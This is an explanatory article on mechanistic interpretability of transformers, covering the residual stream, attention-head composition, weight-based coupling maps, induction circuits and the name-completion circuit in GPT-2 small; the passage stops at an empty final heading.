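# How the specialised parts of a neural network pass results to one another

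## How a transformer's components write and read

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next word. Given "When Barack Obama arrived, the crowd cheered for Barack", a good model puts most of the probability on "Obama". Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. The parts of a transformer specialise during training. One part finds earlier occurrences of a name, and another supplies the surname that usually follows it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what these parts compute. Explaining a whole answer also requires explaining how one part's result reaches the others. In a transformer, each part takes its input from a shared vector and adds its result to that same vector.

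The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The example has ten tokens, and the model keeps one vector for each. In GPT-2 small, a public OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use often, each vector has 768 numbers. The vector for the tenth token, the second "Barack", starts as the sum of the token's embedding, which is the 768 numbers that training assigned to "Barack", and another 768 numbers for the tenth position in the text.

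Then the first layer works on it in two steps. First, twelve attention heads compare position ten with itself and the nine positions before it, fetch information from the positions that match, and each add 768 numbers to the vector at position ten. The heads run in parallel, so none receives what the others are adding. Next, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a bank of 3,072 neurons, runs. Each neuron reads only the vector at position ten, which now includes the heads' additions, and adds something to it. The second layer starts from the result. After twelve layers, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for each of about 50,000 tokens, and "Obama" should get the highest score.

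### The residual stream

This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the view of it as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own and through which all layers communicate. A component, meaning a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron, writes to the stream by adding its output to it. It reads the projection of the stream that its input weights pick out.

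Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the stream at position $i$, as it arrives at layer $\ell$, as a sum:

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c\ \text{before}\ \ell} \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is the write of component $c$ at that position. The equality is exact, so one can split whatever a component reads into contributions from known sources. Many models lack the positional term. Models with rotary embeddings, a popular alternative, use position only in the comparisons that the heads make, without adding it to the stream.

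In a plain layered network, each layer computes $x_{\ell+1} = F_\ell(x_\ell)$, and its output reaches only the next layer. A result from layer 2 can influence layer 9 only if layers 3 to 8 all pass it along. A transformer layer instead adds its output to its input, computing $x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell(x_\ell)$, where $F_\ell$ combines the steps for heads and neurons. The write from layer 2 is therefore still present at full size at layer 9, unless something in between has written its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that this happens, because some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, as one would expect of neurons that erase earlier information. The residual networks common in image recognition also add layer outputs together, but they apply non-linear functions to the stream or at each access to it, so its contents no longer split cleanly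 into separate writes.

Because the stream is linear, none of its 768 coordinates is special. If the whole space were rotated, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it were rotated to match, the model would behave the same way. Researchers therefore look for directions or subspaces (sets of directions) in the stream, and rarely look at individual coordinates.

### Neurons and heads

A neuron has two weight vectors, $r$ and $w$, each with as many entries as the stream. It reads from the stream by taking the dot product $a = r^\top x$, a single number. It then applies an activation function $g$, which in the simplest case turns negative values into zero, and writes $g(a)\,w$ to the stream.

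For example, let the stream have just three dimensions, with $x = (2, 1, 0)$, and let the neuron have reading vector $r = (0.5, 1, 0)$ and writing vector $w = (0, 0, 3)$. Then $a = 2$, so the neuron adds $(0, 0, 6)$ and the stream becomes $(2, 1, 6)$, with its first two coordinates unchanged. A later neuron receives the new result only if its own reading vector has a nonzero third coordinate. How closely the writing and reading vectors have to match is a separate statistical question.

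Heads are more complicated, since they move information between positions. Each head in GPT-2 small has four matrices with 64 numbers on one side and 768 on the other. Three of them read. At the position $i$ where the head will write, $W_Q$ produces a query of 64 numbers. At every position $j$ up to and including $i$, $W_K$ produces a key and $W_V$ a value, again of 64 numbers each. The dot product of query and key, divided by $\sqrt{64}$, is the score of position $j$, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The fourth matrix, $W_O$, carries the weighted mixture of values back to 768 dimensions:

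$$\Delta(i) = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues regrouped the four matrices into two products. The QK circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what it copies from there and writes to the stream. Both products are 768 by 768, but their rank is at most 64 because the head's queries, keys and values have only 64 dimensions. A head's write therefore lies in a subspace with at most a twelfth of the stream's dimensions, and two heads can easily use subspaces that do not overlap.

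In the Obama text, suppose a head at position ten gives a weight of 0.9 to position three, the position of "Obama". The QK circuit determines that weight, and the OV circuit determines what the head moves from the positions it attends to. The head therefore writes $0.9\,W_{OV}\,x_3$ to position ten, plus a little from other positions. If the attention weights are held fixed, what the head writes is a linear function of the residual stream.

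This separation can cause errors, which Elhage and colleagues frequently found in very small models with one layer of heads and no MLP layers. For example, a single head may help to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the scores of "mind" and "bay". But the head must then also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV circuit's effect doesn't depend on which word is attending to "keep".

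The last component to read the stream is the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The score of "Obama", its logit, is the dot product of the "Obama" row with the final stream. Because the stream is a sum, the logit is also a sum, and we can compute how much each component and the embedding contribute to it. The term $W_U W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, describes a direct path from the current token to the output with no layer in between. It tends to encode pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Because this path depends only on the current token, it would still favour "Obama" in a text about a Barack Smith, and only an attention head could bring in "Smith" from earlier in the text.

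### Normalisation and newer designs

Components read a normalised copy of the stream rather than the raw stream. Before each read, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. For the toy stream $(2, 1, 6)$, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2.16, so the first two steps give $(-0.46, -0.93, 1.39)$.

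Most of this does not affect the account above. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by learned weights are the same linear operation on every input, so one can merge them into the matrix that does the reading, and the learned constant into the component's bias. Only the factor $1/\sigma(x)$ changes from input to input. Wang concludes that this factor scales all the writes reaching a given reader at a given position equally, so their ranking stays the same. Wang also concludes that each step in a chain of writes and reads introduces another factor that the weights alone do not determine.

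The stream also tends to grow with depth as layers add to it. Normalisation divides by the stream's overall spread, so the share of any one layer shrinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the Kimi team, which develops a family of large language models, calls this dilution. The team's remedy, Attention Residuals, replaces the plain sum with a weighted average. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes how each layer compares its learned query vector with every earlier layer's output, then takes as its input an average of those outputs weighted by how well they match the query. The model can then learn which earlier outputs to read, "rather than always summing all previous outputs equally" (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). A version that needs fewer computing resources groups layers into blocks and attends to one summary per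 block.

DeepSeek-AI took another route in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a pair of models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Their stream consists of several parallel vectors, stacked in a matrix $X_\ell$, and the update is

$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell\, F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$$

$A_\ell$ blends the parallel streams into the one vector that the layer reads, $C_\ell$ distributes the layer's write over them, and $B_\ell$ mixes the streams on the way to the next layer. The entries of $B_\ell$ are non-negative and every row and column sums to one, which keeps the mixing from amplifying anything. All three mappings depend partly on the input. In such a model, a write from layer 2 still reaches layer 9, but only after six mixings, one at each of layers 3 to 8. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not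 carry over directly. The simple sum holds for GPT-2 and the many models built like it, but results from those models need to be checked again on the newer designs.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input or of the computation. For example, one direction might represent "this token belongs to a politician's name". The projection of the stream onto it would measure how strongly the property is present, and adding a multiple of it to the stream should push the output towards politicians. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature both correlate with the property and causally affect the output. They also apply the term to any geometric structure that meets these two conditions, because some properties lie on curves or other shapes that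 no single direction captures.

The residual stream seems to have too few dimensions for the information it carries. An MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the number of neurons that have written to the stream is a hundred times its number of dimensions. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the stream stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly orthogonal.

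A plane has only two dimensions, but it can represent three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, a component that reads along either of the other arrows gets −0.5 instead of 0, and an activation function that zeroes negative numbers removes this error. Interference is usually much smaller in high dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only 0.036, so a great many features can share the residual stream with little interference, as long as few are present at once.

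Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. The main evidence for it is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. But Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that neurons can come to do this even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

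A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that jointly produce some behaviour. (The QK and OV circuits are circuits in a narrower sense, since each is a product of weights inside one head.) A subcircuit is a small circuit that does one identifiable job. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues the pattern A B C A B with C. Elhage and colleagues found it in a two-layer model that had only attention heads. In the Obama text, an early head would copy information about each token to the position after it, so the stream at position three would hold "Obama" and a trace of the preceding "Barack". At position ten, a later head's query would match that trace, so the head would attend to position three and its OV circuit would copy "Obama" into the prediction.

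Researchers test this causal claim by interfering with the network while it runs. In an ablation, they remove a component's write by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many texts. If removing the later head's write lowers the score of "Obama", the head was contributing to that score.

Activation patching is more specific. The experimenter runs the model on a second text, say "When Barack Smith arrived, the crowd cheered for Barack", saves the head's write at position ten, and puts it in place of the original write during a run on the Obama text. Everything downstream then proceeds as normal. Barez and colleagues define the effect of patching a set of components $S$ as

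$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]}))$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ the original text, $\tilde h$ the replacement activity and $M$ some measure of the output. Here $M$ could be the logit of "Obama" minus the logit of "Smith". If it stands at 5 in the untouched run and at 1 after the patch, the effect is 4, and the head's write must carry something about which surname came earlier, since the two texts differ in nothing else. An effect near zero is harder to interpret. The head may be irrelevant to the choice, or another component may supply the same surname by a different path, and with "Barack" as the current token the direct path favours "Obama" whatever the heads do.

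## When one component's output reaches another

A component's output stays in the residual stream for all later layers, but a later component reads only the part that lies along its own reading directions. Two components can therefore share the residual stream without affecting each other. A channel is a subspace that one component writes to and a later one reads from more strongly than expected by chance. Whether a channel exists depends only on the weights, but whether the network uses it can vary with the text.

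### An example in four dimensions

Suppose the stream has four dimensions and, for now, no normalisation. A component adds $(2, 0, 0, 0)$ to the stream. A later neuron reads along the unit vector $r = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$, so its input is $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$.

If another component then adds $(0, 0, 3, 0)$, the neuron's input stays at 1.2. This write is larger than the first, but its dot product with $r$ is zero. Some other component may still read the third coordinate.

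If a third component adds $(0, 0.5, 0, 0)$, the neuron's input rises by 0.4 to 1.6. The neuron receives only this total, so it cannot separate the 0.4 from the 1.2. If the third component's result is irrelevant to the neuron's function, the 0.4 is interference.

Suppose a later component adds $(-2, 0, 0, 0)$. The stream becomes $(0, 0.5, 3, 0)$, and a neuron that reads along $r$ after this point gets only 0.4. The first message is gone for every component that runs later, although any that ran before the erasure has already received it. Elhage and colleagues saw candidates for this kind of erasure among attention heads as well as neurons. These heads attend mostly to the current token, and their OV circuits have large negative eigenvalues, so they read certain directions and write back the negative. They might delete information only under some conditions.

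### Rotating the stream

Nothing in the example depends on the message being in the first coordinate. Turn the plane of the first two coordinates by 90 degrees, for readers and writers alike. The write becomes $(0, 2, 0, 0)$, the reading direction becomes $(-0.8, 0.6, 0, 0)$, and the neuron still gets 1.2. For any rotation $Q$ of the whole stream,

$$(Qr)^\top (Qw) = r^\top w$$

so every component receives what it received before, and the network gives the same answers. A direction in the stream therefore has no meaning of its own. If we rotated only the writer, so that its message landed in the third coordinate, the neuron would receive nothing, even though the writer had computed the same result.

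Layer normalisation complicates this a little, because its mean subtraction and learned weights affect some directions differently from others. But both can be moved into the reading matrices, as the previous section explained. Wang also removes the mean from every write, since it would be subtracted before any component read it. Layer normalisation then only divides the vector by its standard deviation, which for a vector with mean zero is its length divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Rotation does not change lengths, so the thought experiment still works once the weights are in this form.

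Normalisation also lets the write $(0, 0, 3, 0)$ affect the neuron indirectly, even though the neuron does not read it. Suppose the model divides the stream by the root mean square of its coordinates. Without that write, the stream is $(2, 0.5, 0, 0)$, its root mean square is 1.03, and the neuron gets 1.55. With it, the root mean square is 1.82 and the neuron gets 0.88, which is a little over half as much. In a real model with hundreds of dimensions and thousands of writes, a single write usually changes the stream's total length much less.

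The rotation argument applies only to a finished network. Adam, the usual training algorithm, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so a network that began training in rotated coordinates would not follow the same path. Trained models do end up with some unusual coordinates. In GPT-2 small, for example, coordinates 138 and 447 have the largest typical values.

### Query, key and value composition

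A neuron takes input through one weight vector, while an attention head takes input through its queries, keys and values. An earlier head's output can affect a later head through any of these three routes, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition.

To see the first two, split the stream at each position into the earlier head's write $\Delta$ and everything else, $\bar{x}$. Before the division by $\sqrt{64}$, the later head's score between positions $i$ and $j$ is then

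$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \bar{x}_i^\top W_{QK}\, \bar{x}_j + \bar{x}_i^\top W_{QK}\, \Delta_j + \Delta_i^\top W_{QK}\, \bar{x}_j + \Delta_i^\top W_{QK}\, \Delta_j$$

The first term does not involve the earlier head. The second is K-composition, in which the earlier head's write changes the key at position $j$ and so affects which queries match it. The third is Q-composition, in which the write changes the query at position $i$. The last term involves the write to both the query and the key. Wang proves that this term's normalised strength cannot exceed that of either K-composition or Q-composition, so it needs no separate treatment.

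V-composition changes what the later head copies without changing its attention weights. The earlier head's output passes through the later head's OV circuit, so the two heads together behave like a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. For example, if one head attends to the previous clause and another to the subject of a clause, together they could copy information from the subject of the previous clause.

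The induction circuit depends on K-composition. Its early head is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one before, and its later head is called an induction head. In the Obama text, the early head's write adds a trace of the first "Barack" to the key at position three, and the later head's query at position ten matches it. Writing $t$ for the embedding of "Barack", the part of the score that links position ten to position three is roughly

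$$t^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{induction}}\; W_{OV}^{\text{previous}}\; t$$

If the product of the two matrices gives a high score whenever the two tokens are the same, the induction head will attend to whatever followed the earlier occurrence. This works for any repeated token, because the weights do not need to contain anything about Barack Obama. If the early head had not written to position three, the key there would carry only "Obama" and would not match the query.

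Elhage and colleagues tested this account on their two-layer model. First, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so knowing which words tend to follow each other could not help. The induction heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence. Second, they checked the sign of the match, because a strong connection between the two heads could lower the score of identical tokens instead of raising it. They used the eigenvalues of the expanded matrices, where positive values mean, roughly, that tokens match or promote themselves. The induction heads were at the positive extreme for both matching and copying. The eigenvalues are only a summary, since a matrix with positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some individual tokens.

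V-composition mattered little in that model. Elhage and colleagues measured this by freezing all attention patterns at their normal values and recomputing the output using only paths through a limited number of heads. Adding the paths through two successive heads, called virtual heads, barely changed the loss. They expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, partly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

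Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, give an even more complete picture of an induction circuit, in a smaller model. They trained a transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no MLP layers on lists of item–label pairs, after which the model had to supply the label of a repeated item. The components of this model can only ever write to four subspaces of the stream:

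- the original token and position embeddings
- what the first head retrieves from them
- what the second head retrieves from them
- what the second head retrieves from the first head's output

Each weight matrix had one dominant pattern when re-expressed in terms of tokens and positions. The first head attends to the previous position, the second head matches its query against the token that the first head retrieved, and the output layer produces the token that the second head retrieved.

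For a simplified version of the model, Muşat and colleagues prove that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. Only three of these grew large, one for each step of the mechanism. The second is K-composition reduced to a single number, which sets how strongly the query's item matches the item that the first head has attached to each label. When they let only these three numbers change, the circuit formed in much the same way and slightly faster. However, the simplified model places the heads' outputs side by side instead of adding them together, so the outputs cannot interfere with each other. The result therefore explains how the algorithm works, but not how a model keeps outputs distinct when many are added to the same stream.

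### Measuring a channel from the weights

To compare channels across a whole network, one needs a score for how well a writer's output directions match a reader's input directions. Elhage and colleagues introduced one for pairs of heads, the composition score. Wang extends it to all components and calls it the coupling coefficient:

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

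$W$ is the writer's output matrix, $R$ is the reader's input matrix, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the writer is a head, $W$ is its OV circuit. If the reader is a head, $R$ is $W_{QK}$ for K-composition, $W_{QK}^\top$ for Q-composition and $W_{OV}$ for V-composition. For two neurons, $W$ and $R$ are each a single vector, and $C$ is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. In the four-dimensional example, $C = 0.6$ for the first writer and the neuron.

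Heads write and read in many directions with different strengths. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's squared weight that belongs to its $k$-th main input direction, $q_\ell$ the corresponding share for the writer's $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ the angle between the two. Then

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2 \theta_{k\ell}$$

For example, suppose a head has 80% of its reading weight on direction $a$ and 20% on direction $b$. A writer with 90% of its weight on $a$ and the rest on a direction the head does not read has $C^2 = 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. If the writer's 90% were on $b$ instead, $C^2$ would be $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. The coefficient is high when the writer's strongest output directions coincide with the head's strongest input directions.

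If we rotate one side at random, $C^2$ averages exactly $1/d$. For two unit vectors, we can choose coordinates so that the reader points along the first axis. The squared cosine is then the writer's squared first coordinate. The writer's $d$ squared coordinates sum to one and have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. The formula for heads is a weighted average of such squared cosines, so it has the same mean. The toy example's $C^2$ of 0.36 is not much above the chance level of 0.25 in four dimensions. In GPT-2 small, the chance level is $1/768$, which corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036, so the toy example's $C$ of 0.6 would be far above chance there.

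The variance of $C^2$ depends on how concentrated the reader and writer are. Wang derives this variance exactly and reports how many standard deviations each pair is from chance.

The score ignores sign, so a writer that always suppresses a neuron scores as highly as one that always excites it. It also ignores overall size, because doubling a writer's weights doubles both the numerator and the denominator. And because it averages over all directions of a head, it can miss a narrow but important channel. A method based on singular values can reduce this problem.

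This calculation is also easy to get wrong. Elhage and colleagues' original diagram of their two-layer model showed K-composition from a single early head and almost nothing else. They later found that a software library had reordered the matrices, which preserves eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. The incorrect quantity happened to be large for induction circuits and to filter out other connections. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

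### A map of every pair

Wang computed the coefficient for every pair of writer and reader in seven public models: GPT-2 small, medium and large, GPT-Neo-125M, and three Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small has about 630 million pairs, nearly all of them between neurons, and Pythia-6.9B has about 130 billion.

Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 70–89% of head pairs in each model lie more than two standard deviations above or below chance. Wang calls the pairs below chance avoidant, because the later head reads in directions closer to perpendicular to the earlier head's writes than random directions would be. The following table gives the percentages above and below chance. The first four rows show one model at different points in training.

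| Model | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, untrained | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Pythia-160m, step 1,000 | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| Pythia-160m, step 4,000 | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
| Pythia-160m, step 143,000 (final) | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| GPT-2 small, final | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| Pythia-6.9B, final | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

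An untrained model is at chance level, as expected. Strong coupling appears within the first thousand steps, while most avoidance develops later. The order is the same in Pythia-2.8B. In the finished models, avoidance is most common in V-composition, and in Pythia-6.9B it has almost disappeared from K-composition. Wang leaves open why heads so often write where later heads do not copy from. This may keep a head from copying information that another head has already moved, but the map cannot be used to test this.

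Random rotation is a lenient baseline, however, because training tends to concentrate many components' weights in the same parts of the stream. Two heads can therefore score well above chance without any special relation. By this standard, 47% of the head-to-head connections in GPT-2 small would count as channels. To find the exceptional ones, Wang compared each connection with others of the same kind and the same distance in layers. Only 1,051 of 28,512 passed this stricter test, and at most 5% of those are expected to be false discoveries.

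Links that skip several layers are a normal part of the network's wiring. The share of head pairs with at least one link rises from 6.4% between adjacent layers to 12.5% between the first and last layers. Because each connection is compared only with others at the same distance, this rise shows that exceptional connections are more frequent at long range, not that coupling is generally stronger there. In the full census, heads in layers 2 to 6 couple mainly to the next one to three layers. Heads in the first layer (layer 0) mostly do not couple to heads in layers 1 to 7, but they couple strongly to the last two layers and the unembedding.

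Most pairs of neurons align about as much as chance predicts, but a few align far more. Among GPT-2 small's 623 million neuron pairs, about 14 would have an absolute cosine of at least 0.2 if their directions were random. Wang found 140,927, including 2,066 with at least 0.5. On ordinary text, the activations of these 2,066 pairs have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. This correlation shows that the neurons are active, but it doesn't prove that one drives the other.

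### Testing the map on copying

An algorithm that groups densely linked nodes divided Wang's graph of GPT-2 small's attention heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the model's twelve layers. In each of ten runs, one community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads. Each of those five had its strongest K-composition with the same previous-token head in layer 4. Wang built the graph without using any text or task, so this is good evidence that coupling between heads reflects something about the network's function.

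Wang then ablated the heads in the community, replacing each one's attention-weighted value vector with its average over many test sequences, and measured how well the model could still copy. Each test sequence is 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Without ablation, GPT-2 small's average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token, is 12.6 nats on the first 128 tokens and 0.2 on the repeat. The difference, 12.4 nats, is the benefit of copying.

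Ablating all 30 heads removed 94.7% of the benefit, while ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. Ablating only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, and ablating only the other 25 removed 72.9%. These last two figures add up to more than 100%, so the two groups must overlap in what they do.

The result is just as clear in GPT-2 medium, where the community removes 93.4% of the benefit and random sets remove 2.0%. There the top five induction heads account for only 4.7%, so a researcher who ablated just those heads would conclude that they hardly matter. The other models are less convincing:

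- In GPT-2 large, the community contains a quarter of all heads, and random sets remove more than 20%.
- In Pythia-2.8B, it contains 443 of 1,024 heads. Random heads from outside the community remove only 2.9%, but no control can match it layer by layer without including many of the same heads.
- In GPT-Neo, random sets matched by layer remove 97.1%, almost as much as the community itself, so the test shows nothing.

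### A two-dimensional subspace for copying?

Wang also makes the stronger claim that copying in the whole network depends on just two directions of the stream. To find them, Wang added up the coupling of every head's reading and writing matrices, together with the embedding and unembedding matrices, and took the ten directions that these matrices use most. Wang then kept the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens, because an induction head has to track which token came after which. For the Pythia models, which have no position embeddings in the stream, Wang estimated the positional information from the model's activity, so the method does not rely on weights alone for those models.

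Wang then removed the two directions from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding. The table shows the percentage of the copying benefit lost, followed by the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats. For comparison, it gives the result of removing the two directions in which the stream varies most on ordinary text.

| Model | Two directions from the map | Two directions of greatest variation | Two random directions |
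|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% / +1.6 | 87.4% / +7.0 | 0.2% / +0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% / +3.4 | 88.5% / +7.7 | 1.3% / +0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% / +1.3 | 86.6% / +3.4 | 0.1% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% / +8.1 | 42.0% / +3.8 | 3.0% / +0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% / +9.7 | 78.0% / +7.2 | 0.2% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% / +8.6 | 84.5% / +8.2 | 0.2% / 0.0 |

Removing the two directions greatly reduces copying in every model, but it also does great damage to the prediction of ordinary text. In the Pythia models, the loss on ordinary text rises by 8 to 10 nats, which leaves them about as bad as a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens (a loss of 10.8 nats). A network in that state is unlikely to copy, so its failure is weak evidence of what the two directions do for copying in particular. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the two main directions of the positional information instead destroyed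 slightly more of the copying benefit (87.9%) and did less damage to ordinary text (+6.5 nats).

The case is better for GPT-2 small. Removing the 30-head community raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, which is roughly the effect of disrupting copying alone. Removing the two directions raised it by 1.6 nats, about three times as much, so they must serve other functions too. Removing the directions of greatest variation reduced copying by a similar amount but raised the loss by 7.0 nats.

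Wang points out that the deletion barely changes GPT-2 small's loss on the first block of the copying test. This is weak evidence against general damage, because those tokens are random and even the intact model cannot predict them. Many heads, including induction heads, probably use these directions to keep track of position, so the directions may be necessary for copying without being specific to it.

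### Possible channels and actual traffic

As Wang stresses, the map describes potential connections. It does not show which of them carry information on a given text. A neuron sends nothing while its activation is zero, even if its writing direction perfectly matches a reader. A head with strong K-composition has no effect on a later head if a much larger score elsewhere already determines the later head's attention.

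A large write can add more to a neuron's input than a smaller, better-aligned one. In 768 dimensions, a write of length 100 with a cosine of 0.036, which is typical of chance, adds 3.6 to the input, while a write of length 5 with a cosine of 0.6 adds only 3. The coupling coefficient would rank the second connection far above the first because it doesn't include the size of the writes.

In Wang's ablations, the strength of a single channel was a poor guide to how much the network depended on it. The previous-token head in layer 4 has the strongest K-composition with all five induction heads in GPT-2 small, and it does exactly what the theory of induction requires. Yet ablating it alone removes just 1.9% of the copying benefit, presumably because other heads can supply the same information. Among the neurons that couple most strongly to the induction heads, ablating the top 100 removes 0.6%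 of the benefit, while ablating the top 1,000 removes 19.5%, against 0.1% for random sets of the same size. The map had therefore picked out a relevant population of neurons.

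## Testing whether a signal is used

A strong channel in the weights shows only that one component could affect another. To show that what a component writes is a signal, we have to change it and see a later component behave differently. The most closely studied case is a sentence completion in GPT-2 small. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". It has to detect that "John" occurs twice, carry that result to the last position and copy the other name. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced these steps through 26 attention heads.

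### Present, decodable and used

Information about a property of a text is present in the stream if the stream differs systematically between texts that have the property and texts that lack it. The information is decodable if a probe can recover the property. A probe is a small classifier, usually a weighted sum with a threshold, that researchers train on stream vectors from many texts and test on new ones. The information is used if changing it in the stream changes what a later component does.

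In the example, the repetition of "John" is present from the start, because both tokens are in the stream. But a probe applied only to the second "John" can't detect it at first, because the vector there holds only that token and its position. A head must first compare the two positions and write the result to that vector. The probe can then detect the repetition, but this doesn't show that any other head uses the result.

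Suppose a head writes $(1, 0)$ when a name is a repeat and $(-1, 0)$ when it is new. A probe along the first coordinate is always right. A later neuron that reads along $(0, 1)$ gets zero in both cases, so the information is decodable but this neuron doesn't use it. If an experimenter adds $(0, 3)$ to the stream, the same neuron responds strongly, even though that coordinate never varies on any text. Neither a successful probe nor a response to an added vector is therefore enough on its own to show that the network uses a direction to pass information.

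### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues generated their test sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. They measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. The difference averages 3.56, which makes "Mary" roughly 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name has the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

The table lists the main heads, roughly from early layers to late ones, with their roles in the example sentence. Head 8.6 is head 6 of layer 8, counting both from zero.

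| Heads | Write at | Attend to | What they write | Where it is read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token (2.2, 4.11) | "and" | first "John" | a trace of "John" | keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token (0.1, 3.0) | second "John" | first "John" | where the first "John" is | values of the inhibition heads |
| Induction (5.5, 6.9) | second "John" | "and" | where the first "John" is | values of the inhibition heads |
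| Inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | "to" | second "John" | which position and name to avoid | queries of the name movers |
| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | "to" | "Mary" | "Mary" | unembedding |

An induction head normally copies the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, which here would be "and". In this circuit, the inhibition heads instead use its output to mark where the first "John" appeared, so it does the same job as the duplicate-token heads. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the weights produce this behaviour.

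At the final "to", the inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and very little to the first. They copy information that earlier heads have written at the second "John" (V-composition). Their output then changes the queries of the name movers (Q-composition), so the name movers attend less to the first "John" and more to "Mary".

To test whether the name movers copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the stream vector of each name through these heads' OV circuits and the unembedding. The input name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

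If the model relies on finding a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it less accurate. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" reduced the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name had the higher logit in 23% of cases. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the circuit does predict the result.

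### Path patching along one edge

Ordinary activation patching would replace the write of head 8.6 for every component downstream. If the answer changed, we would not know whether the name movers had responded or some other reader had. Path patching isolates one connection. To test whether the name movers' queries depend on head 8.6, the experimenter runs the model four times:

1. Run it on the original sentence and save every head's output.
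2. Run it on a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "Alice and Tom went to the store. Ruth gave a drink to", and save every head's output again.
3. Run it on the original sentence with head 8.6's output from step 2 and all other heads fixed at their outputs from step 1. Save the queries that the name movers would compute from this stream.
4. Run it on the original sentence once more, giving the name movers the queries from step 3 and letting everything after them respond normally. Measure the logit difference.

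No name occurs twice in the second sentence, so there is no repetition for head 8.6 to signal. Because step 3 fixes the other heads, the change in head 8.6's output can reach the name movers only directly or through MLP layers. If the logit difference falls in step 4, the name movers' queries must have depended on what head 8.6 wrote.

Wang and colleagues repeated this for every head at the final position, averaging over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Four heads, the inhibition heads, caused a large drop. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John".

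### Position and name

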